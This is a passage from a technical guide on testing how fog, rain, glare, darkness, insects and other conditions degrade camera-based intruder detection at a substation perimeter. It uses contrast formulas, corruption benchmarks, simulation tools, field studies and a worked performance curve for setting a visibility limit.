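Visibility, *V*, is the distance at which 2% of the contrast remains, so exp(−*βV*) = 0.02 and *t* = 0.02^(*d*/*V*). When visibility is 200 metres, a person 100 metres away keeps 0.02^0.5, or about 14%, of their contrast, and a person 50 metres away keeps about 38%. If someone's jacket differs from the fence behind it by 40 of the camera's 256 brightness levels in clear air, the difference in this fog is about 15 levels at 50 metres and six at 100. Software could restore the contrast at 100 metres by multiplying it by seven, but this would also multiply the sensor's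 noise by seven.

In *Image quality, meteorological optical range, and fog particulate number evaluation*, Birch, Woo and colleagues (2017) filmed test patterns with a commercial security camera in a 55-metre fog chamber at Sandia National Laboratories in the US. They defined visibility as the distance at which 5% of a lamp's light remains, rather than 2%, so fog with 200 metres' visibility on the 2% definition has 153 metres' on theirs. The substation's target specifies fog with 150 to 200 metres' visibility. If the team's instrument used the 5% definition, the team would be testing in thinner fog than the target requires, with 196 to 261 metres' visibility on the 2% definition. Birch and colleagues also found that fine detail in the picture returned faster than visibility did as the fog cleared, so a visibility reading is an imperfect guide to what the camera can resolve.

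The model is less reliable at night because lamps make the airlight uneven. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Yan and Bengtsson, 2026), a survey of sensors at railway crossings, describes halos around bright lamps and a veil of light scattered back towards the camera. A lamp mounted beside the camera is a poor choice for a foggy site because it lights up the fog directly in front of the lens.

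Fog mainly makes detectors miss objects. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) added artificial fog at ten strengths to footage from ground cameras that watch for drones. The detector found 92% of the drones in clear pictures but only 38% at the third-lightest strength. About 70% of the total loss in average precision, a combined score for finding drones and placing boxes around them accurately, had occurred by that point. A team that tested only clear air and thick fog would not learn how much fog it takes for the system to stop working.

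The artificial fog was thickest at the centre of the picture and took no account of distance, so its ten strengths do not correspond to metres of visibility. Ignoring distance also limits the finding that fog reduced detection of small drones no more than detection of large ones. In real fog, a drone that looks small because it is far away would disappear first.

Training on foggy pictures raised average precision at the fifth fog strength from 0.088 to 0.408, but lowered it in clear air from 0.567 to 0.515. In the thickest fog, even the retrained detector scored only 0.093. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) likewise identifies missed drones as the main failure and fog training as the most consistent remedy.

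Smoke and haze can also make detectors miss people. *AegisBench* (2026) tested detectors that search for people from the air. One of them, Faster R-CNN, found 88% of the people in clean pictures, then 81%, 63% and 30% as the smoke or haze thickened.

### Rain and snow

A falling raindrop crosses the view in about one frame and leaves a streak brighter than the background. In *Rain Removal in Traffic Surveillance*, Bahnsen and Moeslund (2018) studied rain and snow in 22 recordings from fixed cameras at seven road junctions. Software that looks for changes from a stored background can mistake streaks, snowflakes and reflections in puddles for moving objects, causing nuisance alarms. A neural network that has learned the shape of a person is less likely to mistake a streak for a person, but it may still mistake a person's reflection for a real person.

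Farther from the camera, rain streaks merge and act like fog, so the same shower can cause nuisance alarms near the camera and missed detections at the far end of the fence. The scattering coefficient for rain is roughly *aR*^*b*, where *R* is the rainfall in millimetres per hour and *a* and *b* depend on the type of rain. Snow removes about three times as much light as the same amount of water falling as rain.

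Training on footage from the site can make software much more accurate in snow. In a public competition that Bahnsen and Moeslund report, software had to separate moving objects from the background. The best method with default settings scored 0.87 out of 1 on snowy scenes and 0.96 on easy ones. The best method trained on samples from the same scenes scored 0.98 and 0.99, but a new site has no snowy samples to train on until it snows there.

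Cleaning up the picture is less dependable, because changes that make it look better to a guard may make it worse for the software. One rain-removal program improved the separation of objects from the background by 19.7% but made it harder to track points from frame to frame.

Studies disagree about whether rain or fog is worse. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), which uses footage from vehicles, shows fewer detections in rain than in fog. In a test by Birkental and colleagues, the thickest fog reduced a detector's score from 95.6 to 4.8 out of 100. They compare this with an earlier test of the same type of detector, in which torrential rain reduced the score from 95.6 to 47.9. The disagreement means little because the studies have no common scale for the strength of rain and fog.

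### Water, dirt and ice on the glass

A water drop on the front glass can stay for minutes, bending the light and blurring one patch of the picture. The software then misses people in that patch. Condensation or dirt can affect the whole view, and Yan and Bengtsson note that snow and ice can block a camera's view completely. *RemGuard's health tips for effective remote CCTV monitoring* warns that cameras without heaters may freeze.

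The greatest danger is that a camera loses its view and nobody notices. A camera blocked by ice sends no alarms, just like a working camera watching an empty fence, so a guard whose screen stays blank until an alarm arrives will not see the ice.

*CCTV for CNI Perimeter Security guidance* (2017), from the British government's then adviser on protecting infrastructure (CPNI), recommends that somebody look at the picture from every perimeter camera at least once every five minutes. At CPNI's average of five seconds per picture, checking the substation's 20 cameras would take 100 seconds of every five minutes, or a third of the guard's time.

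### Low sun and glare

When the sun shines into the lens, it overexposes the part of the picture around it. Some of the light also scatters inside the lens or off dirt on the glass, which spreads a pale haze over the rest of the picture. The camera then shortens its exposure to compensate, which darkens people outside the glare. These effects make the detector miss people, but not for long. At London's latitude, the sun climbs about nine degrees in the first hour after an equinox sunrise, which is enough to take it out of the top of the picture on a level camera with the substation's field of view.

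In *AegisBench*, Faster R-CNN found 88% of people when there was no glare, and 84%, 77% and 63% at three strengths of glare from water. Glare had a milder effect than haze, but reflections seen from the air poorly represent the glare in a camera facing the sun.

Headlights produce similar glare at night. They also sweep bright patches along the fence, which can set off nuisance alarms.

### Darkness and sensor noise

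Photons arrive at random, so the number a pixel collects varies from one exposure to the next. If the average is *N*, this variation, called noise, is about √*N*. Suppose a person is 10% brighter than the background. If the background gives each pixel 10,000 photons, the person adds 1,000 and the noise is about 100, so the person stands out. In dimmer light, where the background gives only 100 photons, the person adds ten and the noise is also about ten, so the person is hard to distinguish from noise. Raising the camera's gain doesn't help, because it amplifies the noise as much as the person.

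Darkness mostly causes misses. Noise reduction can make this worse, because it often averages successive frames, which blurs anyone who moves. The *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, the list of vision hazards that Zendel and colleagues' method produced, adds that a sensor receiving no light still generates noise, which the software may treat as real input. Darkness can therefore also cause an occasional unwanted alarm.

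*Enhancing Video Analytics Accuracy via Real-time Automated Camera Parameter Tuning* (2021) measured how person detection changes over a day, using fixed cameras outside airports and baseball stadiums. With default camera settings, average precision varied by up to 38% between four periods from morning to evening. The last period ended at 8 p.m., so the variation could be larger over a whole night.

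Lamps are the usual remedy for poor light. CPNI recommends even lighting of at least 3 lux on both sides of the fence, and 5 lux when the lamps are new. The substation's team could measure the light with a hand-held meter before volunteers do any crawl tests.

### Shadows, wind and hot air

The shadow of a cloud or a swaying branch mainly causes nuisance alarms, because it can look like a moving object. Yan and Bengtsson explain that a single camera can't measure depth and may mistake a shadow for an obstacle, whereas a pair of cameras can show that the shadow lies flat on the ground. A deep shadow can also hide a person.

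Wind shakes the mast as well as the branches. If camera 14 swings by a tenth of a degree, its picture shifts by about six pixels, or 17 centimetres at a distance of 100 metres. Slow sway makes every edge in the picture appear to move, so software that compares frames produces nuisance alarms. Fast vibration blurs each frame and causes missed detections. In the earlier test that Birkental and colleagues cite, heavy motion blur cut the detector's score from 95.6 to 21.9, more than torrential rain did.

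Installers can reduce nuisance alarms by tuning the system to the site, but CPNI warns that this can take more than a year because some conditions occur only in certain seasons. It advises that most perimeter systems produce fewer than ten "false alarms" per kilometre per day, a term it uses for all unwanted alarms. For the substation's two kilometres of fence, the limit is fewer than 20 a day, which a windy night with 100 would far exceed. CPNI also cautions that a system that learns to ignore harmless events may learn to ignore regular behaviour it should report.

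Pockets of warm and cool air above sun-heated gravel bend light by different amounts, which makes distant edges ripple. The effect is usually small at 100 metres, but it may cause a camera watching a kilometre of border to miss people.

### Insects and spiders' webs

Many night cameras have infrared lamps around the lens. Light weakens with the square of the distance, so a spider's web ten centimetres from the lamps receives 40,000 times as much light per square centimetre as a person 20 metres away. The threads appear as broad, bright streaks that move in the wind, and a moth near the lens can look as large as a person. *RemGuard's health tips for effective remote CCTV monitoring* therefore calls cameras with built-in infrared lamps far from ideal for remote monitoring.

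Insects and spider webs mainly cause nuisance alarms, although a thick web can also hide the fence. Wenson Zhou of the camera manufacturer Hikvision lists both among common triggers in *Beyond the fence*, an article in the trade magazine *asmag.com*. He says that his company's newer cameras cut unwanted alarms by more than 90%, but a buyer should ask for evidence from a site with spiders.

### The NRTK list of risk factors

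A team can check its risk map for gaps by comparing it with *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision*, a list from the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), which is a software library for testing computer vision. The list names 20 factors and gives a root cause for each. The earlier version lists no NRTK simulation for ten of them. The newer version adds one for the distortion that wide-angle lenses cause, which leaves nine factors without a simulation.

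| Root cause | Factors that NRTK or a linked library can simulate | Factors with no simulation yet |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Vibration, poor focus, sensor noise, dirt on the lens, water drops on the lens, wide-angle distortion | Text printed over the picture, night mode |
| Optic path (the air between camera and target) | Mist, fog and snow; turbulence | Clouds |
| Target | Too much or too little light, shadows, glare | None |
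| Between frames | None | Compression errors, failure of the video feed, unstable frame rate, sudden change of view |
| Inference (what the model has learned) | None | Viewing angle unlike the training pictures |
| Labels or other input | None | Incorrect data accompanying the video |

Knowing the root cause of each factor can help identify who should deal with it. A technician can clean a lens and an electrician can add a lamp, but nobody can remove fog.

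None of the factors that arise between frames has a simulation, though they matter a good deal to an alarm rule that needs several detections in a row. A rule that requires ten successive detections takes 0.4 seconds to trigger at 25 frames a second and two seconds at five. In those two seconds, someone running at five metres a second covers ten metres. A feed that freezes on one picture is another way to lose the view without anyone noticing.

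NRTK's newer list also includes severity ratings for some factors. Fog, drops on the lens, vibration and turbulence are rated high, while sensor noise and extreme light levels are rated low. These general ratings shouldn't replace a site's own, since darkness is a serious problem at an unlit fence and turbulence usually isn't at 100 metres. The list has no entry for insects or webs. It associates unfamiliar viewing angles with aircraft and satellites, although a camera on a tall mast also views people from above.

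### Why the confidence score may give no warning

A detector's confidence scores often fall as the view gets worse, but an owner can't count on the alarm log for a warning. Once a person's score drops below the threshold, the log looks the same as it would for an empty fence.

When bad conditions make a detector miss objects, its remaining detections can still look normal. In Birkental and colleagues' experiment, the fog-trained model's correct detections clustered around a confidence of 0.8 at every strength of fog, and its boxes stayed about as accurate as before, even as its average precision dropped from 0.515 to 0.093. Somebody who reviewed only the alarms would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

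Recording the scores below the threshold would help only a little, because a low score may come from a hidden person or from a bush. Measuring something that is certain to be there is safer. The substation's owner could put a black-and-white board at the far end of each stretch, keep it lit at night, and have software compare its contrast with the value on a clear day. The owner's operating limit is a visibility of 150 metres. At that limit, a board 100 metres away keeps 0.02^(100/150), or about 7%, of its contrast. When the reading falls to 7%, the guard should send the foot patrol. The same board would reveal ice on the glass or a camera that somebody had turned.

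### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects emit because they are warm. Most of this radiation has a wavelength of around ten micrometres, about 20 times that of visible light. The camera needs no lamps, so it can detect a person at a fence in complete darkness. According to CPNI, thermal cameras generally detect people at longer range than ordinary cameras do.

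Heavy rain impairs thermal and visible-light cameras about equally. Raindrops are much larger than the wavelengths of either infrared or visible light, so the formula that Bahnsen and Moeslund give for rain applies to both. *PDIWS* (2023), a collection of thermal images for training intrusion-warning systems, therefore overstates thermal cameras' robustness in claiming that neither nightfall nor severe weather influences them.

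How much fog impairs a camera depends on the size of the droplets. Droplets much smaller than ten micrometres scatter little thermal radiation, so thermal cameras have an advantage over visible-light cameras in haze and thin fog. In the Sandia chamber, Birch and colleagues found that most droplets measured about 1.4 micrometres, but much of the water was in droplets of around 34 micrometres, which also block thermal radiation. Thick fog can therefore make both kinds of camera fail, as it reportedly did during the drone alarm at London's Gatwick Airport.

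Thermal cameras depend on differences in temperature, which can disappear. Suppose the outside of an intruder's jacket is at 18°C and the wall behind him cools from 30°C in the afternoon to 10°C before dawn. When the wall reaches 18°C in the evening, the jacket disappears against it. Engineers call this thermal crossover. The intruder's face and hands may still show, but the detector then has to recognise a person from those parts alone. Rain can have a similar effect by cooling the jacket and the wall to nearly the same temperature.

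*Seasons in Drift* covers eight months of recordings from fixed thermal cameras at one location. It finds that changes in detection performance were most closely related to temperature, humidity, the day-night cycle, and the amount of activity in the scene. Since activity is one of these factors, weather can't explain all of the change.

In a competition based on these recordings, ChaLearn's *2022 Seasons in Drift Challenge at ECCV* (2022), the organisers' baseline detector had an average precision of 0.155 in January and 0.044 in September. The best entry scored 0.305 in January and never fell below 0.231, so better methods can remove much of the seasonal loss. But *Robust Thermal Image Object Detection Challenge* (Johansen, Parola and colleagues, 2026) found that the leading methods of 14 teams still had failures that depended on the month. It used data from *LTDv2* (2025), which contains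 more than a million frames recorded over nine months. A thermal camera that passes its tests in January should therefore be tested again in summer.

Using visible and thermal cameras together helps when a condition affects only one of them. *TriNetra* (2026) combines pictures from both and estimates how reliable the thermal picture is at each moment. If that estimate falls to zero, the system uses only the visible picture. This could help at thermal crossover if the fence is lit, but not in fog thick enough to hide the person from both cameras.

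The system is also limited by what the guard can see on the screen. CPNI notes that software can detect a person in a thermal picture from a few moving pixels, but that a human needs the person to fill at least 10% of the screen's height. With the substation camera's field of view, a standing adult fills less than that beyond about 56 metres. The software might raise a correct alarm for someone at 100 metres, and the guard might dismiss it because he can see only a pale dot.

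## Simulated, recorded and live tests of operating conditions

The fog formula predicts how much contrast a distant person keeps, but not whether camera 14 will raise an alarm. To find out, the team has to test the detector on real or simulated fog. The team can add fog to clear pictures, render artificial scenes, replay footage recorded in fog, or hold live trials.

| Method | Input | Procedure | Output | Cost | What a pass shows |
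|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images | Clear pictures or clips in which someone has marked the people | Software adds the condition at several strengths, and the detector processes each version | Detection at each strength | Hours of computing | The detector tolerates this alteration |
| Rendered scenes | A 3D model of the site, people, lamps and weather | Graphics software produces video in which everyone's position is known | Detection for any mix of place, movement and weather | Weeks of modelling, then little per test | The detector copes with the modelled scene |
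| Recorded footage | Video of real weather, with a list of the events in it | The team plays the video to the detector | Detections and unwanted alarms | Months of filming and marking, then little per replay | The detector copes with that weather, as another camera saw it |
| Live trials | The installed system, volunteers and a visibility or rain gauge | People cross the watched area in real or artificial weather | The share of crossings that produce an alarm in time | Many nights of staff time, or the hire of a test site | The whole system met its target in those conditions |

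Altered pictures usually go straight into the detector, so they don't test the lamps, the lens or the guard, but they are much faster to run than live trials. In NRTK's *Demonstrating Fog/Haze Perturbations*, a worked example from the testing library whose list of risk factors appeared earlier, a small detector took 57 milliseconds per picture on a laptop's processor. At that rate, testing 60 ten-second clips at 25 frames a second, each in four strengths of fog, takes about an hour. Running the same 240 tests as five-minute live walks takes 20 hours of fog of the right density, and a team may have to wait a whole winter to get that much. A team can therefore use altered pictures to decide which conditions to test live.

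Rendering is useful for scenes that nobody can film safely, such as a person crawling beside live transformers. The software also computes the distance to every object, so it can make fog thicken with distance. But the detector may perform differently on rendered people than on real ones. The team can check this by filming a volunteer walking at the fence on a clear night and rendering the same walk. If the detector's results differ between the two, adding fog to the rendered version won't produce useful results.

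### The 2019 corruption benchmarks

Much of today's testing with altered images follows a design from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. A corruption, in this sense, changes how a picture looks without changing what it shows. They applied 15 corruptions at five severity levels to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection for testing whether software can name the main object in a picture. This gave 75 altered versions of the collection. The corruptions fall into four groups:

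- **noise:** Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise;
- **blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- **weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- **digital:** contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich scale the error rates by those of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. If *E*(*s*, *c*) is a network's error rate for corruption *c* at severity *s*, and *A*(*s*, *c*) is AlexNet's, the corruption error is

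CE(*c*) = [*E*(1, *c*) + … + *E*(5, *c*)] / [*A*(1, *c*) + … + *A*(5, *c*)].

The mean corruption error is the average over all 15 corruptions. A second measure, the relative corruption error, subtracts each network's error rate on clean pictures from every term before dividing.

Suppose a network's error rates in five strengths of fog are 30%, 35%, 40%, 50% and 65%, which add up to 220, and AlexNet's add up to 350. The network's corruption error is 220/350, or 63%. The relative error subtracts five times each network's clean error rate from its total. If the clean error rates are 24% for the network and 44% for AlexNet, the relative error is (220 − 120)/(350 − 220), or 77%. Part of the network's lead in fog therefore comes from its lower error rate in clear air.

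The real results followed this pattern. ResNet-50, a much newer network, had a clean error rate of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, and a mean corruption error of 76.7%. But by the relative measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no gain in robustness between the two. Newer networks made fewer mistakes overall, but their error rates rose about as much when the picture got worse.

The benchmark made results comparable, because everyone used the same alterations and researchers were not supposed to train networks on them. But it is a poor guide to performance at a particular site. The five levels have no physical unit, so "fog, level 3" does not correspond to a known visibility in metres. The fog is a random cloud pattern that does not depend on distance from the camera.

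The average also depends on which corruptions are in the list. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) calls two corruptions overlapping when networks that resist one also tend to resist the other, and argues that this overlap affects the quality of the estimate. The three kinds of noise probably overlap. For each of the seven networks that Hendrycks and Dietterich tabulate, the three noise scores lie within six points of one another, so the average may count nearly the same weakness three times while fog counts once. The substation's owner would do better to ignore the average and look at the separate results for fog, snow and motion blur.

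### From naming objects to finding them

A security camera has to find people who may be small and far away, which is harder than naming the main object in a photograph. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) applied the same 15 corruptions to three detection datasets: PASCAL VOC and COCO, which contain everyday scenes, and Cityscapes, which contains street scenes.

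They average a detector's score, *P*, over all corruptions and severities, and then divide by its score on clean pictures:

mPC = (1/15) Σ*c* (1/5) Σ*s* *P*(*c*, *s*), and rPC = mPC / *P*(clean).

The first figure is the mean performance under corruption, measured in average precision, and the second is that mean as a share of performance on clean images.

Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector at the time, kept 60% of its performance on clean images on PASCAL, 50% on COCO and 33% on Cityscapes. The strongest detector that Michaelis and colleagues tested on COCO kept 65%. They note that Cityscapes contains many small objects. Detection at the far end of the substation's fence, where a person is about 61 pixels tall, may therefore degrade more than an average over large, nearby objects suggests.

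They also found that the size of the change to a picture doesn't predict the loss. Fog changes nearly every pixel but leaves the local pattern of edges intact. Impulse noise changes only a few pixels but does much more harm. People choosing severity levels by eye could easily spend their effort on pictures that look terrible but barely affect the detector.

These detectors are old, but the 2026 tests by Birkental and colleagues and in *AegisBench* also found large losses in artificial fog, smoke and haze.

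### Alterations with physical units

A severity level is more useful when it corresponds to something the team can measure at the site. NRTK provides this correspondence for some conditions by altering images according to a model of the camera. Its simulations of vibration, poor focus and turbulence use an optical transfer function, which gives the fraction of contrast that remains in coarse and fine detail.

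For random vibration, the usual formula for this share is exp(−2π²*σ*²*f*²), where *σ* is the typical (root-mean-square) movement in pixels during an exposure and *f* is the number of times a pattern repeats per pixel. At the substation, one pixel covers 2.8 centimetres at 100 metres. If wind shakes the camera by one pixel, stripes that repeat every two pixels keep less than 1% of their contrast, while stripes that repeat every ten pixels keep 82%. The detector would lose the texture of a distant person's clothing but keep most of the outline. The team can measure the mast's movement on a windy night and enter that figure instead of guessing between level 2 and level 3.

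NRTK's haze simulation is simpler. It takes a strength factor, an optional depth map of each pixel's relative distance, from 0 to 1, and an optional sky colour. Without the depth map and sky colour, it only reduces the picture's contrast. According to NRTK's *Haze Simulation Module*, the function approximates light scattering without modelling the full physics of the atmosphere, and is suited to early screening.

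The demonstration tests a small version of the YOLO11 detector on one aerial photograph of a street:

1. The detector processes the clear picture and finds five people, 15 cars, two trucks and a motorcycle. The test uses these detections as ground truth.
2. The tester runs the whole procedure with a haze factor of zero. The score should be 1.0, because nothing has changed, and it is.
3. The software makes 30 versions of the picture, with haze factors evenly spaced from 0 to 4.
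4. The detector processes each version. A detection counts as a match if its box overlaps the original box sufficiently, with a shared area at least half of the area that the two boxes cover together.
5. The tester plots average precision against the haze factor, overall and for each type of object.

Using the detector's own results as ground truth avoids labeling people by hand, but it leaves out anyone the detector missed in clear air. If the detector finds 80% of people in clear pictures and 90% of that group in haze, the test reports 90%, although the detector found only 72% of everyone in haze. According to NRTK, this score measures change, not absolute ability, so the substation's team would need to have its clips labeled by hand before comparing results with a pass mark.

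The overall score also gives each type of object equal weight. The single motorcycle counts as much as all 15 cars, so failing to detect it removes a quarter of the score. The substation's team should use only the result for people.

To adapt the test, the team could take 60 clips of volunteers crossing in clear air, 50 metres from the camera. It would build the depth map from the known layout of the fence and replace the sky colour with the colour of lamplit fog. It should also feed the pictures to the detector at the size the installed system uses. The demonstration software shrinks each picture to 640 pixels across. On the substation's 1,920-pixel-wide pictures, that would reduce a person at the far end from 61 pixels tall to about 20.

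The haze factor has no unit, but the team can convert it into visibility if the factor multiplied by the depth value takes the place of *βd* in the fog formula. For a person 50 metres away with a depth value of 1, the factor would be 3.91 × 50 / *V*, where *V* is the visibility in metres. That gives 0.39 for a visibility of 500 metres and 1.96 for 100 metres. The team can check the conversion by comparing the contrast of a fence post before and after the alteration. At a factor of 1.96, about 14% of the contrast should remain.

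The default settings in NRTK's water-drop simulation, which models how drops on the glass bend light, can give misleading results. *Water Droplets Simulation Module* suggests 20 drops for a light case, 50 for a medium one and 200 for a heavy one. *WaterDropletPerturber* lists the other settings, including drop size, the amount of blur, the refractive index of water and a default focal length of 400. If that focal length is in pixels, as is usual in such models, it gives a view about 135 degrees wide at the substation's picture size. The substation's cameras have a 30-degree view, so the default would bend the scene incorrectly. The team should also repeat the test with several random arrangements of drops, because a drop may or may not cover the person in the image.

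### Does artificial weather predict real weather?

Simulated tests save time only if their results help predict how a detector performs in real weather. Michaelis and colleagues provide some evidence on this, because they tested the same type of detector on altered images and on real driving videos. They trained one version of Faster R-CNN on ordinary pictures, one on pictures repainted with the textures of randomly chosen paintings, and one on both. They repainted the pictures to make the detector rely less on texture.

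The real weather footage came from BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving videos labeled by weather and time of day. The researchers trained the detectors on clear or daytime scenes, then tested them on scenes with rain, snow or darkness. For fog, they used a version of Cityscapes with carefully simulated fog. They count this among their tests of real-world distortions, but because the fog was simulated, the comparison with real weather covers only the other three conditions.

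| Training pictures | Average of 15 corruptions (Cityscapes) | Simulated fog, about 200 metres' visibility | Real rain | Real snow | Real night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.2 | 18.7 | 27.6 | 23.6 | 21.5 |
| Repainted | 14.7 | 22.5 | 21.0 | 18.7 | 16.8 |
| Both | 17.2 | 26.2 | 28.0 | 24.2 | 22.5 |

The figures are average precision out of 100. The detector trained on both kinds of picture comes first in every column. The detector trained only on repainted pictures beats the ordinary one in both simulated columns but comes last in real rain, snow and darkness. A buyer who used the simulated results to choose between those two would have picked the worse one for all three real conditions.

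The size of the losses under simulated corruption doesn't carry over to real conditions either. The ordinary detector kept 33% of its clean performance under the 15 corruptions, but 99% in real rain, 85% in snow and 72% at night. Michaelis and colleagues explain that many of the "rainy" pictures show only wet roads, so the comparison is between harsh artificial damage and mild real weather. The better training also helped less in real conditions. It raised the score by 41% under corruption, but by less than 3% in snow and about 5% at night. The two smaller gains might come from chance variation between training runs.

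This evidence covers one type of detector, retrained for each collection, and mostly traffic objects. Still, a simulated test looks more useful for finding candidates and weaknesses than for predicting a detection rate. A 2019 study cited by Michaelis and colleagues gives some support for the first use. Georg Volk and others trained a detector on artificial rain and reported better results on real rain, so artificial rain must resemble real rain in some way that matters to a detector, even if the scores differ.

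The strength of the simulated fog is measured in physical units, so the substation's team could test fog of the same density live and compare the results. It couldn't do this with the 15 corruptions, whose strength is given only as a level, such as "level 3". The fog's scattering coefficients of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre correspond to visibilities of about 780, 390 and 200 metres, at which the ordinary detector kept 83%, 69% and 51% of its clean performance.

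### Recorded footage and artificial weather

Recorded footage contains real rain, along with reflections, wet glass and wind, and testers can run every version of the software on the same shower. The i-LIDS footage library exists for this kind of test. A weather label alone is not enough, as the mild "rain" in the driving videos shows. Someone also has to measure the rainfall or visibility during filming, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it afterwards.

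The team also can't change what the intruder does in a recording. If the volunteers all walked, the team can't use the footage to learn whether the system detects someone crawling. The footage also shows the weather through another camera's lens and compression, so good results don't prove that camera 14's picture is good enough.

Some test sites can produce artificial weather. *Investigation of ADAS/ADS Sensor and System Response to Rainfall Rate* reports tests of a camera, lidar and radar in the weather area of the Virginia Smart Roads, which can produce rain along a 200-metre range. The tests used an automatic emergency braking scenario, with a vehicle and stand-ins for vulnerable road users as targets. A team using such a site can choose the rainfall rate and repeat it. Natural rain may still differ in drop size and in the wind and grey light that accompany it.

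Fog chambers are often too short for testing security cameras. The Sandia chamber where Birch and colleagues tested a camera is 55 metres long, so it can't fit a person 100 metres away. Thicker fog can make up for the shorter distance, because in the fog formula the fraction of contrast that remains depends only on distance divided by visibility. A person at 50 metres in fog with 100 metres' visibility keeps 14% of their contrast, the same as a person at 100 metres with 200 metres' visibility. A lens with half the focal length would make the nearer person appear the same size as the farther one. The chamber could then reproduce the far end of camera 14's stretch fairly well, except for the lamps and the dirt on the camera's glass.

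### Three weeks at six road junctions

Staged trials last a few nights, so measuring how often a camera stops detecting over months of ordinary use requires monitoring it in service. Traffic engineers do this with the cameras that detect vehicles at signals, where thousands of cars a day provide test cases.

*Performance Evaluation of Different Detection Technologies for Signalized Intersections in Minnesota* (Grossman, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) covers six junctions around Minneapolis and St. Paul. Four had the Autoscope Vision camera system and two had Iteris Vantage Next. The researchers collected video between November 2021 and October 2023, but their failure analysis uses detector records only from 20 December 2022 to 10 January 2023.

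The researchers had no complete record of passing cars, so they compared each camera with an older detector at the same junction, such as a wire loop in the road. For each hour, they correlated the surrounding 13 hours of traffic data with the usual pattern for that time of the week. They counted a correlation below −0.6 as an anomaly, because it meant that the counts were rising when they normally fall, or the reverse. If the camera showed an anomaly and the older detector did not, they recorded a camera malfunction. They then looked for weather measurements that had changed along with the traffic data, and used software to check the video for a blocked lens.

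Iteris had fewer malfunctions per camera than Vision overall, but it had more during a severe snowstorm on 4 January and was more prone to blocked lenses. Grossman and colleagues linked malfunctions to low visibility more often than to any other weather factor, in 70% of cases for Vision and 62% for Iteris. The number of failures also varied a lot between junctions.

The percentages for visibility deserve little trust. The researchers assumed that visibility affects the cameras and used that assumption to decide which other weather factors to count. They also warn operators about visibility between 6.5 and 7.5 miles, which is more than ten kilometres and would hardly affect a camera watching a junction. Average weather during failures means little without the average weather during normal operation. The two products also stood at different junctions, so any difference between them could come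 from the product or the place.

The method also can't detect a camera that misses the same share of cars every hour. If a road usually carries 100, 200 and 400 cars in three successive hours and the camera counts 50, 100 and 200, the correlation is 1, even though the camera has missed half the traffic. The study therefore finds periods when a camera's counts stopped following the usual traffic pattern, but it doesn't give a detection probability.

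Its interviews with the people who run the signals may be more useful to a camera owner. Hennepin County, which has 450 signals, called heated lenses "absolutely necessary" and spends $188,000 to $218,000 a year on cleaning lenses, or roughly $420 to $480 per junction. St. Paul reviews all its systems every three weeks and after strong winds. Both operators blame the weather for most failures and rely on central monitoring to notice them.

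Grossman and colleagues also describe an earlier University of Idaho trial that compared products side by side, which avoided the problem of different sites. The trial covered four video systems, two radar systems, one thermal system and two hybrids, and none was best in all conditions. An owner comparing two cameras should likewise mount them on the same pole.

Long observation is harder at a substation because almost nobody climbs the fence, but the nightly patrol could provide regular test events. If a guard walks past all 20 cameras once a night and logs the time, the owner gets 7,300 known crossings a year in every kind of weather, at almost no extra cost. A guard who walks upright in a reflective jacket is much easier to detect than an intruder, so the results wouldn't show that the system meets its target. They would, however, show the owner the same night if a camera is blind and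 misses even the guard.

### A performance curve for camera 14

A test in one band of fog with one pass mark shows the owner only whether the system passed in that band. If the team repeats the test at several visibilities, it gets a performance curve, which shows the visibility at which the system stops being good enough.

Suppose that over one winter, volunteers walk to the fence 60 times at each of four visibilities. Every walk ends in the middle of camera 14's stretch, 50 metres from the camera. The target is still a detection probability of at least 0.90 at 95% confidence.

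| Visibility | Contrast left at 50 metres | Detections out of 60 | Observed rate | Lower 95% bound | Meets the 0.90 target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 metres | 82% | 60 | 100% | 0.95 | Yes |
| 500 metres | 68% | 59 | 98% | 0.92 | Yes |
| 200 metres | 38% | 51 | 85% | 0.75 | No |
| 100 metres | 14% | 30 | 50% | 0.39 | No |

The lower bound is the detection probability at which a result this good or better would occur only 5% of the time. The formulas that gave the number of trials also give these bounds. With no misses, *p*⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* is 0.951. With one miss, *p* is about 0.923, and the other two bounds come from the same calculation with more terms.

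The system therefore meets the target only down to a visibility of 500 metres, where a second miss would have pushed the bound just below 0.90. The owner needs evidence that the system also works in fog with 200-metre visibility, and 51 detections out of 60 walks don't provide it. They don't prove that the system is inadequate either, because a system with a true detection probability of exactly 0.90 would miss nine or more of 60 walks about 14% of the time.

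A straight line between the observed rates at 500 and 200 metres crosses 90% at about 310 metres. A supplier might propose that as the limit, but the estimate does not account for the uncertainty in either rate, and nobody has tested the system at 310 metres. If the owner wants a limit below 500 metres, the team should make another 60 walks at around 350 metres.

Testing several visibilities gives a poor system several chances to pass by luck. The team can prevent this by deciding beforehand to judge the results in order, from the clearest air to the thickest fog, and to stop at the first failure. If fog never improves detection, this keeps the chance of setting the limit in fog that is too thick at 5%. The bounds also assume that the walks are independent, so they are too favorable to the system if most of the 60 walks were on one or two nights.

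Because of this result, the operating limit, which is the visibility below which a foot patrol takes over, has to rise from 150 metres to at least 500 metres. The patrol will go out on many more nights. At a visibility of 500 metres, the test board at the end of each stretch, 100 metres from the camera, keeps about 46% of its contrast. The guard should therefore send the patrol when the reading falls to 46%, instead of waiting for 7% as under the old limit.

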